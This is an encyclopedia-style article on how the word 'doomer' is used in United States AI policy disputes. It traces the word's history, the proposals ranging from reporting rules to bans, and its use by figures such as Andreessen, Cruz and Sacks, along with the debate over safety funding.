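# The word "doomer" in United States AI policy disputes

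## What "doomer" means and which AI rules are in dispute

In disputes over United States AI policy, "doomer" is a mostly pejorative word for someone who warns that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. It started as internet slang for people who expected civilisation to collapse. From 2023, investors, columnists and eventually government officials used it for people who worry about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Some of them later applied it to legislators and advocates who wanted AI companies to test their systems, report on them or pay for the harm they cause. Those rules would let companies keep building AI, while other people want them to stop. The dispute over the word is largely about whether it conflates the two groups, so that a senator who proposes a reporting bill has to defend the views of an activist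 who wants data centres closed.

### The word before AI

In 2008 Patrick White of *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, reported that "doomer" was used on internet forums about peak oil, where members expected oil supplies to fail and society to collapse with them. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, urged readers of his website to eat lower on the food chain, refit their homes and consider not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, wrote survival advice that told fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude". Both men assumed society would collapse and planned for life afterward.

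In September 2018, a cartoon called the Doomer appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board whose users were inventing mock character types modeled on "boomer". The Doomer was a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who, as Kaitlyn Tiffany wrote in *The Atlantic*, had "simply stopped trying".

Climate politics brought the word to a wider public. Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* in 2019 that people should stop pretending they could avert climate catastrophe. *Deep Adaptation*, a self-published paper by the sustainability professor Jem Bendell, went further and gave civilisation no chance of avoiding a near-term breakdown. Readers had downloaded it more than half a million times by March 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann called the paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense". He said its "doomist framing" would lead people down "the very same path of inaction" as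 outright denial of climate change.

Mann complained that doomism makes people do too little, whereas opponents of AI regulation who use "doomer" usually complain that the people they mean want governments to do far too much. The older sense of the word is misleading in the AI debate because few people in it are fatalists. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and puts the probability of catastrophe above 95 per cent, campaigns to prevent it.

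### What people mean by it now

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on a question-and-answer site by specialists and volunteers, distinguishes three beliefs that can get someone called a doomer. The first is that AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, a view shared by many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies. The second, common at MIRI, is that extinction is highly probable. The third is that extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent, which the entry says is an uncommon view about AI. Some people also use the word for anyone who wants AI development stopped, however likely that person thinks extinction is. AISafety.info objects that the word conflates how dangerous advanced AI is with whether and when to build it, which the site considers partly separate questions.

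The usual measure of pessimism is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. Tim Tyler, a programmer, was probably the first to write it that way, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and newspapers began using it after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Estimates range across nearly the whole scale. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who in 2023 wrote one of the best-known essays against AI pessimism, says zero. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, says more than 50 per cent on his own view, but 10 to 20 per cent after allowing for the opinions of others. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a pessimistic minority raised the mean to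 14.4 per cent.

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, has proposed replacing the single word with names for bands on this scale. People below 2 per cent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2 to 20 "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80 "AGI-grim", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system competitive with people at almost any task. The names have not caught on. The percentages are also hard to compare, since people who quote a p(doom) seldom agree on what counts as doom, by what date, or whether the figure assumes that someone builds AGI at all. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* reports that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when an interviewer asked for her figure, but said it was about 15 per cent when asked if she meant zero. The same entry cites the writer Isaac King, who thinks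 that professing a high number serves partly to signal membership in a social group.

Khan's 15 per cent is within the range of 10 to 25 per cent given by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A number of that size is very weak evidence of what the person who gives it wants from Congress.

Someone who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction may still want weaker rules than someone who thinks it probably won't. Ruth, an invented example, puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent but asks only for a law that makes AI companies publish their safety plans. She thinks that no government could enforce a ban and that a failed one would drive the work into secret military laboratories. Martin, also invented, puts the chance at 3 per cent but wants a worldwide ban with no end date. He reasons that 3 per cent of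 eight billion people is 240 million expected deaths, and that no product is worth that. Ruth would vote against Martin's ban, yet a columnist could call either of them a doomer in a familiar sense of the word. *Some reasons to not say doomer* argues for dropping the word, partly because of such confusions, while at least one critic of the people called doomers has answered that those people never agreed on another name.

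### The range of policies

The rules that people have proposed for AI companies run roughly from weak to strong.

| Policy | What it means for a company that builds frontier models |
|---|---|
| Reporting | It tells the government or the public about its safety plans, large training runs or serious incidents |
| Testing | It checks a model for dangerous capabilities |
| Audit | It lets outsiders check its tests and its promises |
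| Liability | It pays for harm that its models cause |
| Licensing | It needs official permission to train or release a model |
| Temporary pause | It stops training models above a certain level until a set date or a set condition |
| Indefinite ban | It stops, with no date for starting again |

The order is only approximate, because unlimited liability could deter a company more than a licensing office that approves every application would. Reporting, testing, audits and liability are moderate rules, which a company can meet while it continues development. Bills such as California's SB 1047 of 2024 rely mainly on these rules. A ban advocate calls for halting or prohibiting advanced AI development, temporarily or indefinitely.

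A licensing requirement is a strict form of regulation if a competent company can meet its terms, but it is effectively a ban if nobody can. Much of the argument over particular bills is about which of these a clause resembles.

### What the warnings of 2023 asked for

The best-known request for a halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023 and that later gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they were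 not calling for "a pause on AI development in general".

The same letter also lists moderate rules, including tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and a regulator dedicated to AI. Someone who signed it to support audits would therefore also be on record as supporting a moratorium.

Nine days later, Future of Life Institute staff published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They denied seeking any "pause or ban on all AI research and development" and said that systems already on the market could stay there. They said the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". They also described the pause as lasting six months, but the letter sets six months as a minimum and gives no maximum. Critics who suspected an open-ended halt could point to the letter's wording, though the letter falls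 well short of demanding a permanent one.

Yudkowsky thought it far too weak. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which *Time* published later that March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and ended by demanding that we "shut it all down". He wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange if that's what it takes" to reduce the risk from such runs. Readers accused him of calling for nuclear strikes. He denied this and said that states should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened a nuclear response.

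Two months later, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy. Now known as the Statement on AI Risk, it was announced in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, and says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did three men whose companies were racing to build the systems in question, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke in the release of guardrails and new institutions, but signing the statement did not commit anyone to his programme or any other. A signature shows that the signatory took extinction seriously, but reading it as support for a ban is hard to reconcile with the fact that the heads of the three companies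 signed.

### What ban advocates ask for

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, the protest movement PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can make such systems safe and keep them under democratic control. The pause would cover any model that has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of training), or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, would be exempt. PauseAI also proposed a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an international agency to approve large training runs and releases.

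Much of this is formally licensing. But PauseAI would let an agency approve a training run above that line only if someone could guarantee its safety, and the group accepts that the problem may have no solution, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". PauseAI later used the wording "temporary pause". In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), the group described its public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI that a binding treaty would eventually secure. How long the pause lasted would depend on the science. PauseAI also lists developer liability among its measures, arguing that it would slow the field down, and has said that California should pause on its own.

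MIRI (2024) wrote more bluntly that it wants to persuade the major powers to end frontier AI development everywhere in the world. Its researchers have since drafted a treaty for such a shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states stop dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep access to today's safe applications.

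MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty under which governments would monitor any training run above 10²² FLOP and forbid any above 10²⁴, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them into monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better chips. Signatories could impose sanctions on any state or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, launch targeted cyber or military attacks on it. The draft is stricter than the 2023 pause letter, which would have stopped only the training of models larger than existing ones, because it would also forbid training another GPT-4.

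MIRI does not expect governments to start with a halt. It suggests that the United States and China first track their chips and share limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only afterwards negotiate limits. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written partly in answer to members of Congress, describes easier laws as "stepping stones to more ambitious legislation". An opponent of a reporting bill can therefore quote a ban advocate who treats reporting as a first step. The quotation is good evidence of what MIRI would like to build on such a law, but not of what the legislator who wrote the bill intends. A MIRI staff member wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that the institute asks for a halt, perhaps lasting decades, because it thinks nothing less will be enough, so the request is not an opening bid.

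Some organisations are harder to classify. Seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, in a letter supporting licensing. In 2025 it launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. A legislator who accepts the institute's help with an audit bill is therefore working with advocates of a ban, even if the bill itself contains no ban.

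### Merging and its three grades

Merging means treating people who propose moderate rules as ban advocates. Someone can do this without using the word "doomer", and calling Yudkowsky a doomer merges nobody, because he does advocate a ban. Suppose that a state senator named Hale introduces a bill requiring developers of frontier models to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Her opponents could merge her with ban advocates to three different degrees.

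The mildest form of merging is naming, which means calling an author or a bill "doomer" without saying that either seeks a ban, as in "Hale's doomer bill would bury our start-ups in paperwork." The speaker makes a claim about paperwork and adds a label. How much merging occurs depends on whether the listener thinks of Hale as a worrier or as a person who wants AI shut down.

Association links a bill's author to ban advocates through shared funders, staff or beliefs. For example, a critic might say, "The group that helped Hale write her bill lives on the same donor's money as people who want to outlaw AI." Such a statement may be true, and anyone can check it against grant records, but it doesn't show whether the money affected the bill's text.

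In equation, the speaker says that the bill is a ban, works as one or is meant to lead to one, as in "Hale's bill would end AI development in this state." This is the strongest charge. It is also the easiest to test when it concerns what the bill is or does, because readers can compare it with the text and, if the bill passes, with what companies do next. An opponent would have a fair point in calling Hale's bill a ban if it required developers to prove that a model could never cause serious harm. A claim about where the bill is meant to lead is harder to settle, because it depends on Hale's motives or on a forecast about later legislatures.

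## How the word reached manifestos, op-eds and the White House

Writers were already calling people "AI doomers" in the spring of 2023, and in August 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. Over time, speakers have applied the word to people who expect extinction, people who worry about jobs or hate speech, donors who fund research on AI risk and, in 2026, AI companies themselves. Sacks used it in general statements without tying it to a named bill. Senator Ted Cruz listed the policies he opposed but used other words to describe them.

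### Uses before June 2023

The term "AI doomer" probably first appeared in casual posts on Twitter or on forums such as LessWrong, where users had argued about AI catastrophe for years, though this is a guess based on how slang usually spreads. The term was in use by April 2023, when Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, published "The AI Doomers' Playbook" on the website Techdirt. The article came out weeks after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide shutdown.

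The newsletter of the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about new technology, also ran an item on "the original AI doomer", evidently the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It must have appeared before 6 June 2023, because Andreessen linked to it in an essay published that day. The headline makes sense only to readers who have heard of later AI doomers, so the newsletter's followers presumably already knew the word.

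### Andreessen's first essay

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he described AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and predicted that it would improve almost everything people care about. He attributed the public's fear of AI to a moral panic, which various people were using to demand "new AI restrictions, regulations, and laws".

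To explain who those people were, he borrowed a scheme from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The laws kept the Sabbath sober, as Baptists wanted, and gave bootleggers a day without legal competitors. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity and that only new laws can prevent disaster. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. He argued that when the Baptists make the moral case, the bootleggers get the rules they want, and the result is regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to protect established firms from competitors. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which supporters promoted as a remedy for banks that were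 "too big to fail", but he wrote that the same banks are now much larger.

Andreessen said that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right, so a legislator who takes AI risk seriously could accept his warning and write exemptions for small companies. The warning is about licensing and similar rules, which a large firm can meet more easily than a small one, and it has little force against a ban. The original bootleggers profited from prohibition by selling alcohol illegally, whereas under a ban the head of an AI company would have to stop building the product. Andreessen made separate arguments against a ban in the same essay, which was about one panic and its "doomers".

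Andreessen also widened the category of bootleggers. A cynic would suspect, he wrote, that it includes some apparent Baptists, those paid by universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets to attack AI. The original page had links under these words. Judging by their order, "universities" led to a Stanford news item about a report on AI's progress and risks, and "think tanks" to a Brookings article whose address reads "the US government should regulate AI". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed the Stanford link and found researchers who already worked at the university and had reported many benefits along with some causes for concern. Jacobs called the description of them as people paid to attack AI "a plain old lie". The link doesn't support Andreessen's charge, though it can't show that he meant to deceive. The Brookings link, if the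 order is a reliable guide, is better evidence of merging, because it presents an argument for regulation as the work of people paid to spread panic.

Andreessen raised pay again when he questioned the motives of people who warn about extinction. He wrote that there is "a whole profession" of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers who "are paid to be doomers", and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. He seems to have linked no source for this claim. It is odd that he included AI ethicists, because many of them work on problems such as bias and surveillance and have complained that talk of extinction distracts from those problems. Andreessen would also fail his own test, since he ended the essay by saying that he and his firm were thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they could. A reader who discounts the warnings of paid pessimists should also discount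 an investor's optimism.

### From a ban to airstrikes

In the essay's main statement about what these people want, Andreessen wrote that true believers in killer AI are arguing for extreme restrictions "ranging from a ban on AI development, all the way up to military airstrikes" on data centres, and nuclear war.

This sentence also had links, and their order suggests which words they belonged to. "A ban on AI development" apparently linked to a *New York Times* story of 29 March 2023 with "musk-risks" in its address, almost certainly the paper's report on the pause letter, which Elon Musk had signed. "Airstrikes" linked to Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, and "nuclear war" to a blog post about "lunatics" who would risk one to stop AI.

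If this matching is right, Andreessen cited the pause letter as a call for a ban on AI development. It is fair to call its signatories ban advocates, since they asked for a halt, but that halt was much narrower than he implied. His account of Yudkowsky was more accurate, though accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange is different from arguing for nuclear war.

The list is less misleading than its attribution to "these actors", which refers to true believers in general. Andreessen had just written that some of them were "actual innovators of the technology", and a link beside that passage leads to the *Times* story about Hinton leaving Google. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, and the one-sentence statement he did sign proposed no policy. Yet a few lines later Andreessen described the Baptists' position as one that "is already calling for physical violence". He had good evidence of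 what Yudkowsky was prepared to accept, but he wrote as though a movement had asked for it. Jacobs, who thought Yudkowsky "pretty weird", rightly objected that Yudkowsky was hardly a typical critic of AI and that Andreessen had treated his extreme views as characteristic of all critics.

He explained the extremity by saying that AI risk "has developed into a cult". In the version on the website of his firm, a16z, he took a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and added his own words in brackets. These identified the believers as "AI risk doomers", and the dramatic events that alone could change the world as AI bans, airstrikes and nuclear strikes on unregulated AI. One nearby link led to a LessWrong post about its writer's experience at and around MIRI. Such accounts may be good evidence about life in a few Californian organisations, but not about whether advanced AI is dangerous or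 what a senator in another state wants to do about it.

Jacobs complained that Andreessen never answered the question of whether AI would kill everyone and "just called names". That is unfair, because Andreessen also made two arguments about AI. He argued that AI has no goals because, unlike an animal, it is not alive and did not evolve to compete, and he asked what observation could prove the pessimists wrong. Both arguments have well-known replies, such as that a chess program works reliably toward winning without being alive. Still, someone could accept them without believing anything about cults.

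### Doomers of other kinds

Andreessen called extinction the "first and original AI doomer risk", but he also used "doomer" for people who fear that AI will damage society by producing hate speech and misinformation. Later he wrote of "automation-kills-jobs doomers", who in his view wrongly assume that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. By the end of the essay, a doomer could be anyone with a serious worry about AI other than the two he shared: that criminals and hostile governments would misuse it, and that China would win the race to develop it.

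The press picked up the broad sense immediately. The next morning, Gordon (2023) covered the essay for *Fortune* in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, with "doomers" in the headline. His leading example of a "doomer" myth was the idea that AI could harm society through hate speech and misinformation. He pointed out that earlier systems, such as Microsoft's short-lived chatbot Tay, had in fact started producing racist language. A *Fortune* reader new to the word would have thought a doomer was someone who wants chatbots moderated.

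The breadth matters because some of Andreessen's objections apply to more proposals than others. He doubted that AI called for any new laws, since hacking, theft and terrorism are already crimes. If people identified a new bad use, he proposed banning that use, and he wanted companies and governments to use AI for defence. He had no need to distinguish moderate rules from a ban because he saw little use for either. But his most vivid argument, that enforcement would take a world government controlling every computer and "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters", applies only to a ban, since an office with some lawyers can enforce a law that makes a few large companies publish their safety plans.

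In the essay's passage on hate speech, Andreessen wrote that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", because any framework for restricting terrible content attracts agencies and pressure groups that demand more restrictions. If AI safety rules work the same way, a reporting duty could lead to something much stricter. Andreessen drew the lesson from social media and applied it to what AI systems may say, but not to safety testing. A test for dangerous capabilities would not necessarily expand as speech codes do.

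### The manifesto, which avoids the word

On 16 October 2023, Andreessen published a second and more famous text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, counted 5,200 words and 113 repetitions of "We believe". The manifesto does not use the word "doomer". Its closest term is "doom loop", which Andreessen applied to central planning.

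He used several related terms instead. He listed "existential risk" first among the names for what he called a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign", ahead of "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He described "Luddites" howling at progress alongside communists, and called "deceleration" an enemy. He insisted that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". This was milder than anything he had written about paid doomers in June, although he went on to attribute the mistaken ideas to resentment and bitterness. His "patron saints" included the Pessimists Archive and @BasedBeffJezos, the account of a founder of effective accelerationism. Members of that online movement, known as e/acc, want technology to advance as fast as possible and call their opponents "decels".

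The manifesto is harsher than the first essay on the question of degree. Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it existed, are "a form of murder". *404 Media*, a technology news site, ran its report under the headline *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. He had written about deceleration, which is different from regulation, since a rule requiring companies to report incidents after the fact need not slow their research at all. But the headline is a reasonable reading of "any". By Andreessen's reasoning, a testing requirement that delayed a medical model for a month would lead to deaths, and a ten-year ban would lead to more. Someone who holds this view sees moderate rules and a ban as smaller and larger amounts of the same harm, and will not think it unfair to treat their supporters alike.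 The view depends on leaving out any lives that testing would save.

### Bloggers and essayists

Other writers also cited Yudkowsky's defence of airstrikes. *AI doomers will doom us*, a post on Haldar's personal blog adapted from a video script, opens with the claim that "the AI doomers are everywhere, and they want to start blowing up stuff". The evidence that follows is about Yudkowsky, who had gone on a podcast and defended airstrikes on data centres, so it does not support a claim about doomers in general. Haldar's complaint that the podcast's hosts did not object is fair. A plan that risks nuclear war to avoid a hypothetical catastrophe needs hard questioning, and anyone who supports it has to explain why the known danger is the smaller one.

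The word also appeared in criticism of strategy, such as the essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. When a link to it appeared on LessWrong, one reader disputed its account of why the people it calls doomers want to buy time. He wrote that most of those he heard from wanted time for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He argued that such progress accumulates, whereas institution-building often does not. He was about as pessimistic as the stereotypical doomer, and had come to doubt that even a hundred years of work would be enough.

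### Senator Cruz and Vice-President Vance

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, submitted a statement for a hearing on AI transparency on 12 September 2023. The committee published it as *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. Cruz did not use the word "doomer", but he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and said that the Biden administration and some of his colleagues had embraced "doomsday AI scenarios" to justify regulation. He listed the proposals he meant: licensing, a new agency to police computer code, and impact assessments before anyone could use an AI system.

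Cruz's reasoning resembled Andreessen's from three months earlier. Both men described AI as code that humans make, compared fear of it to past panics over automobiles and weaving machines, and warned about China. Cruz may not have read Andreessen's essay, since these arguments were common among opponents of technology regulation long before 2023.

Cruz was more exact than Andreessen because he listed three proposals, and readers could check whether they were as onerous as he said. But he then offered his alternative: "Instead of riling fears and pausing AI development, let's pause before we regulate." None of the three proposals would necessarily pause AI development, though harsh licensing terms or long impact assessments could delay a product. Cruz nonetheless portrayed his colleagues as wanting a pause, which mildly equates them with doomers without using the word.

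In July 2024 Cruz blamed companies in his opening statement at a committee session on several AI bills. The statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, was close to a full version of the bootlegger theory. He said wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the danger of their own products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the resulting bureaucracy, which protects them from competition. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical". On the same day he promoted the Take It Down Act, a bill he had introduced with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, to make platforms remove sexual images of real people published without their consent, including AI fakes. He was therefore willing to regulate a harm that had already occurred, but objected to rules based on predictions.

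By September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and had his own AI bill, the SANDBOX Act. It would let a company request a two-year waiver from a federal regulation that obstructs its use of AI, if the company took responsibility for reducing risks to health and consumers. In his speech introducing the bill, which the committee published as *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, Cruz did not use "doomer" or "doomsday", and he used "existential" only for the race with China.

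Vice-President JD Vance also used a related phrase at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The phrase is a mocking description of people who worry about safety, but it doesn't identify them or their proposals, so a listener could apply it to Yudkowsky or to an engineer who tests models for a living.

### David Sacks

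The word reached the White House through David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host who became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. His best-known use of it was in a post on X, where he wrote, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates the post to 9 August 2025, less than six weeks after the Senate dropped a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

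Unlike most people who used the word, Sacks specified which prediction he was attributing to doomers. According to the full text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on an economics blog, they had expected a "rapid take-off" in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Sacks replied that the best models were scoring about the same on benchmarks and that companies kept overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible" during such a take-off. He added that models were specialising, in coding or mathematics for example, and still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He concluded that power over AI was spread among five American companies and that this was good news the "Doomers" had not expected.

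His observations were a fair argument against the claim that one company had already pulled away, but weaker evidence about the future, as Sacks partly conceded when he wrote that the race "could change". Someone who expects self-improvement to speed up suddenly once AI can do most AI research would also have predicted close competition until then. The post did discuss some dangers that don't depend on a take-off. Sacks thought the most likely bad outcome was a "marriage of corporate and state power" that would use AI for censorship and control, and he argued that competition made this harder. But he left out misuse by criminals or terrorists, who might use a widely available model to make a weapon. Close competition doesn't prevent that and might make it more likely.

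The post mentions no bill or legislator. Marginal Revolution endorsed it but took a more balanced view, saying that GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, counted against extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, challenged Sacks's separate claim that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" were as overhyped as AGI. Lichtenberg cited a survey in which layoffs had jumped by 140 per cent in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". That category is too loose to show how many jobs AI had replaced. The exchange shows that two years after Andreessen's essay, "doomer" still covered both extinction and unemployment.

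Three months later, Sacks turned from the forecast to the people behind it. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported on 10 November that Sacks had posted about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes Dwight Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex. Sacks used it for a network of groups that he claimed rich donors from effective altruism had paid to turn Americans against AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement, and some of its donors fund work on existential risk from AI. Sacks relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who had written about the doomers' playbook in 2023. This is one of the few documented cases of the idea passing from a commentator to an official.

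Sacks cited a poll as evidence of the effect on public opinion: 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, however, including how freely people can criticise a national project. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the billionaires' concerns. If he is right, a campaign about superintelligence poorly explains the American figure.

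The November phrase was a clear case of association. Weiss-Blatt's map of the network includes university laboratories, blogs and hundreds of groups, some of which promote strict regulation while others want a moratorium. The word "complex" implies that they are all a single thing with a single purpose.

In January 2026, Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) described a "so-called AI doomer mindset" and defined a doomer as someone who believes that "unconstrained AI" will eventually do humanity more harm than good. Both the phrase and the definition are the magazine's own. The definition is broad enough to include a legislator who expects great benefits from AI under a few sensible rules. Fortune also reported that Sacks had equated arguments for better safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race for AI dominance. If that paraphrase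 is accurate, he had gone further than in either of his 2025 posts, because moderate rules are meant to produce safety infrastructure.

| Date | Speaker | Word or related term | Target | Policy named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen, investor | "paid to be doomers" | Safety researchers and ethicists | A ban, but no bill |
| September 2023 | Cruz, senator | "doomsday AI scenarios" | Biden administration, colleagues in Congress | Licensing, a new agency, impact assessments |
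| October 2023 | Andreessen, investor | "existential risk", "deceleration" | Ideas hostile to technology | No AI bill |
| July 2024 | Cruz, senator | "existential dangers" | AI companies and their allies | AI bills before the committee, as a group |
| February 2025 | Vance, vice-president | "hand-wringing" | Talk of safety | None in that remark |
| August 2025 | Sacks, White House adviser | "Doomer narratives" | Forecasts of a rapid take-off | None |
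| November 2025 | Sacks, White House adviser | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | EA donors and the groups they fund | None in the quoted phrases |

### Sriram Krishnan

In a 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump had chosen as a White House adviser on AI, faulted the industry for its own "doomer" messaging. Sacks had instead blamed donors outside the companies. Cruz had made much the same complaint as Krishnan in 2024 without using the word, and Andreessen had suggested in 2023 that some people who build AI dramatise its dangers to make their work seem more important. The complaint has some merit, since the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction.

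Before he joined the White House, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that published the phrase "paid to be doomers." The word had been in headlines for years by the time he joined the administration, so he may not have learned it at the firm.

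## The case that the label describes one funded movement

People who defend the broad use of "doomer" say that it names a real coalition. In their account, a few rich EA donors fund both campaigns to halt AI and the groups that draft moderate rules. Both kinds of group share staff and a belief that AI may kill everyone, and the moderate rules are the part of their programme that a legislature might pass. They conclude that a voter who hears only about a reporting requirement is missing important context.

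Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made this case in the most detail. She calls the network a "top-down movement" rather than a grassroots one, and thinks its members are treated too leniently in public. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), her review of a documentary about AI, she complained that the film never told viewers what its pessimists had asked for elsewhere. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, appeared as a worried expert, but viewers weren't told that he had argued for a 20-year pause. The film placed Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. Weiss-Blatt pointed out that the Future of Life Institute had given his organisation $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. That grant is good evidence that at least one funder wanted separate groups to coordinate what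 they told the public.

### How the count reached $1 billion

In December 2023, Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars in grants since 2014 meant to reduce existential and similar risks from advanced AI. She left out work on jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation. She took the grants from EA organisations' websites and from public databases such as Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smaller sums came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is linked to the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and from the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, before his conviction for fraud.

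In a post on X, preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she wrote that the $500 million figure and another summary's $883 million had both omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. The institute had obtained that money by selling donated cryptocurrency. Including it, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By December 2024 her figure was $1.6 billion, apparently because newer data had raised Open Philanthropy's share from $735 million to about $780 million. When Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", Roytburg reported "more than $1 billion", a cautious version of these totals.

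The $1.1 billion total is added correctly but combines different kinds of items. Less than half is grants that donors paid out. The rest is $665 million that one organisation received and may largely still have. Open Philanthropy's share includes grants under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks", which covers more than AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a narrower figure of $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. A billion dollars is a fair rough estimate of the wealth available to people who worry about existential risk from AI, but a poor guide to what anyone has spent on campaigning for laws, let alone for a ban.

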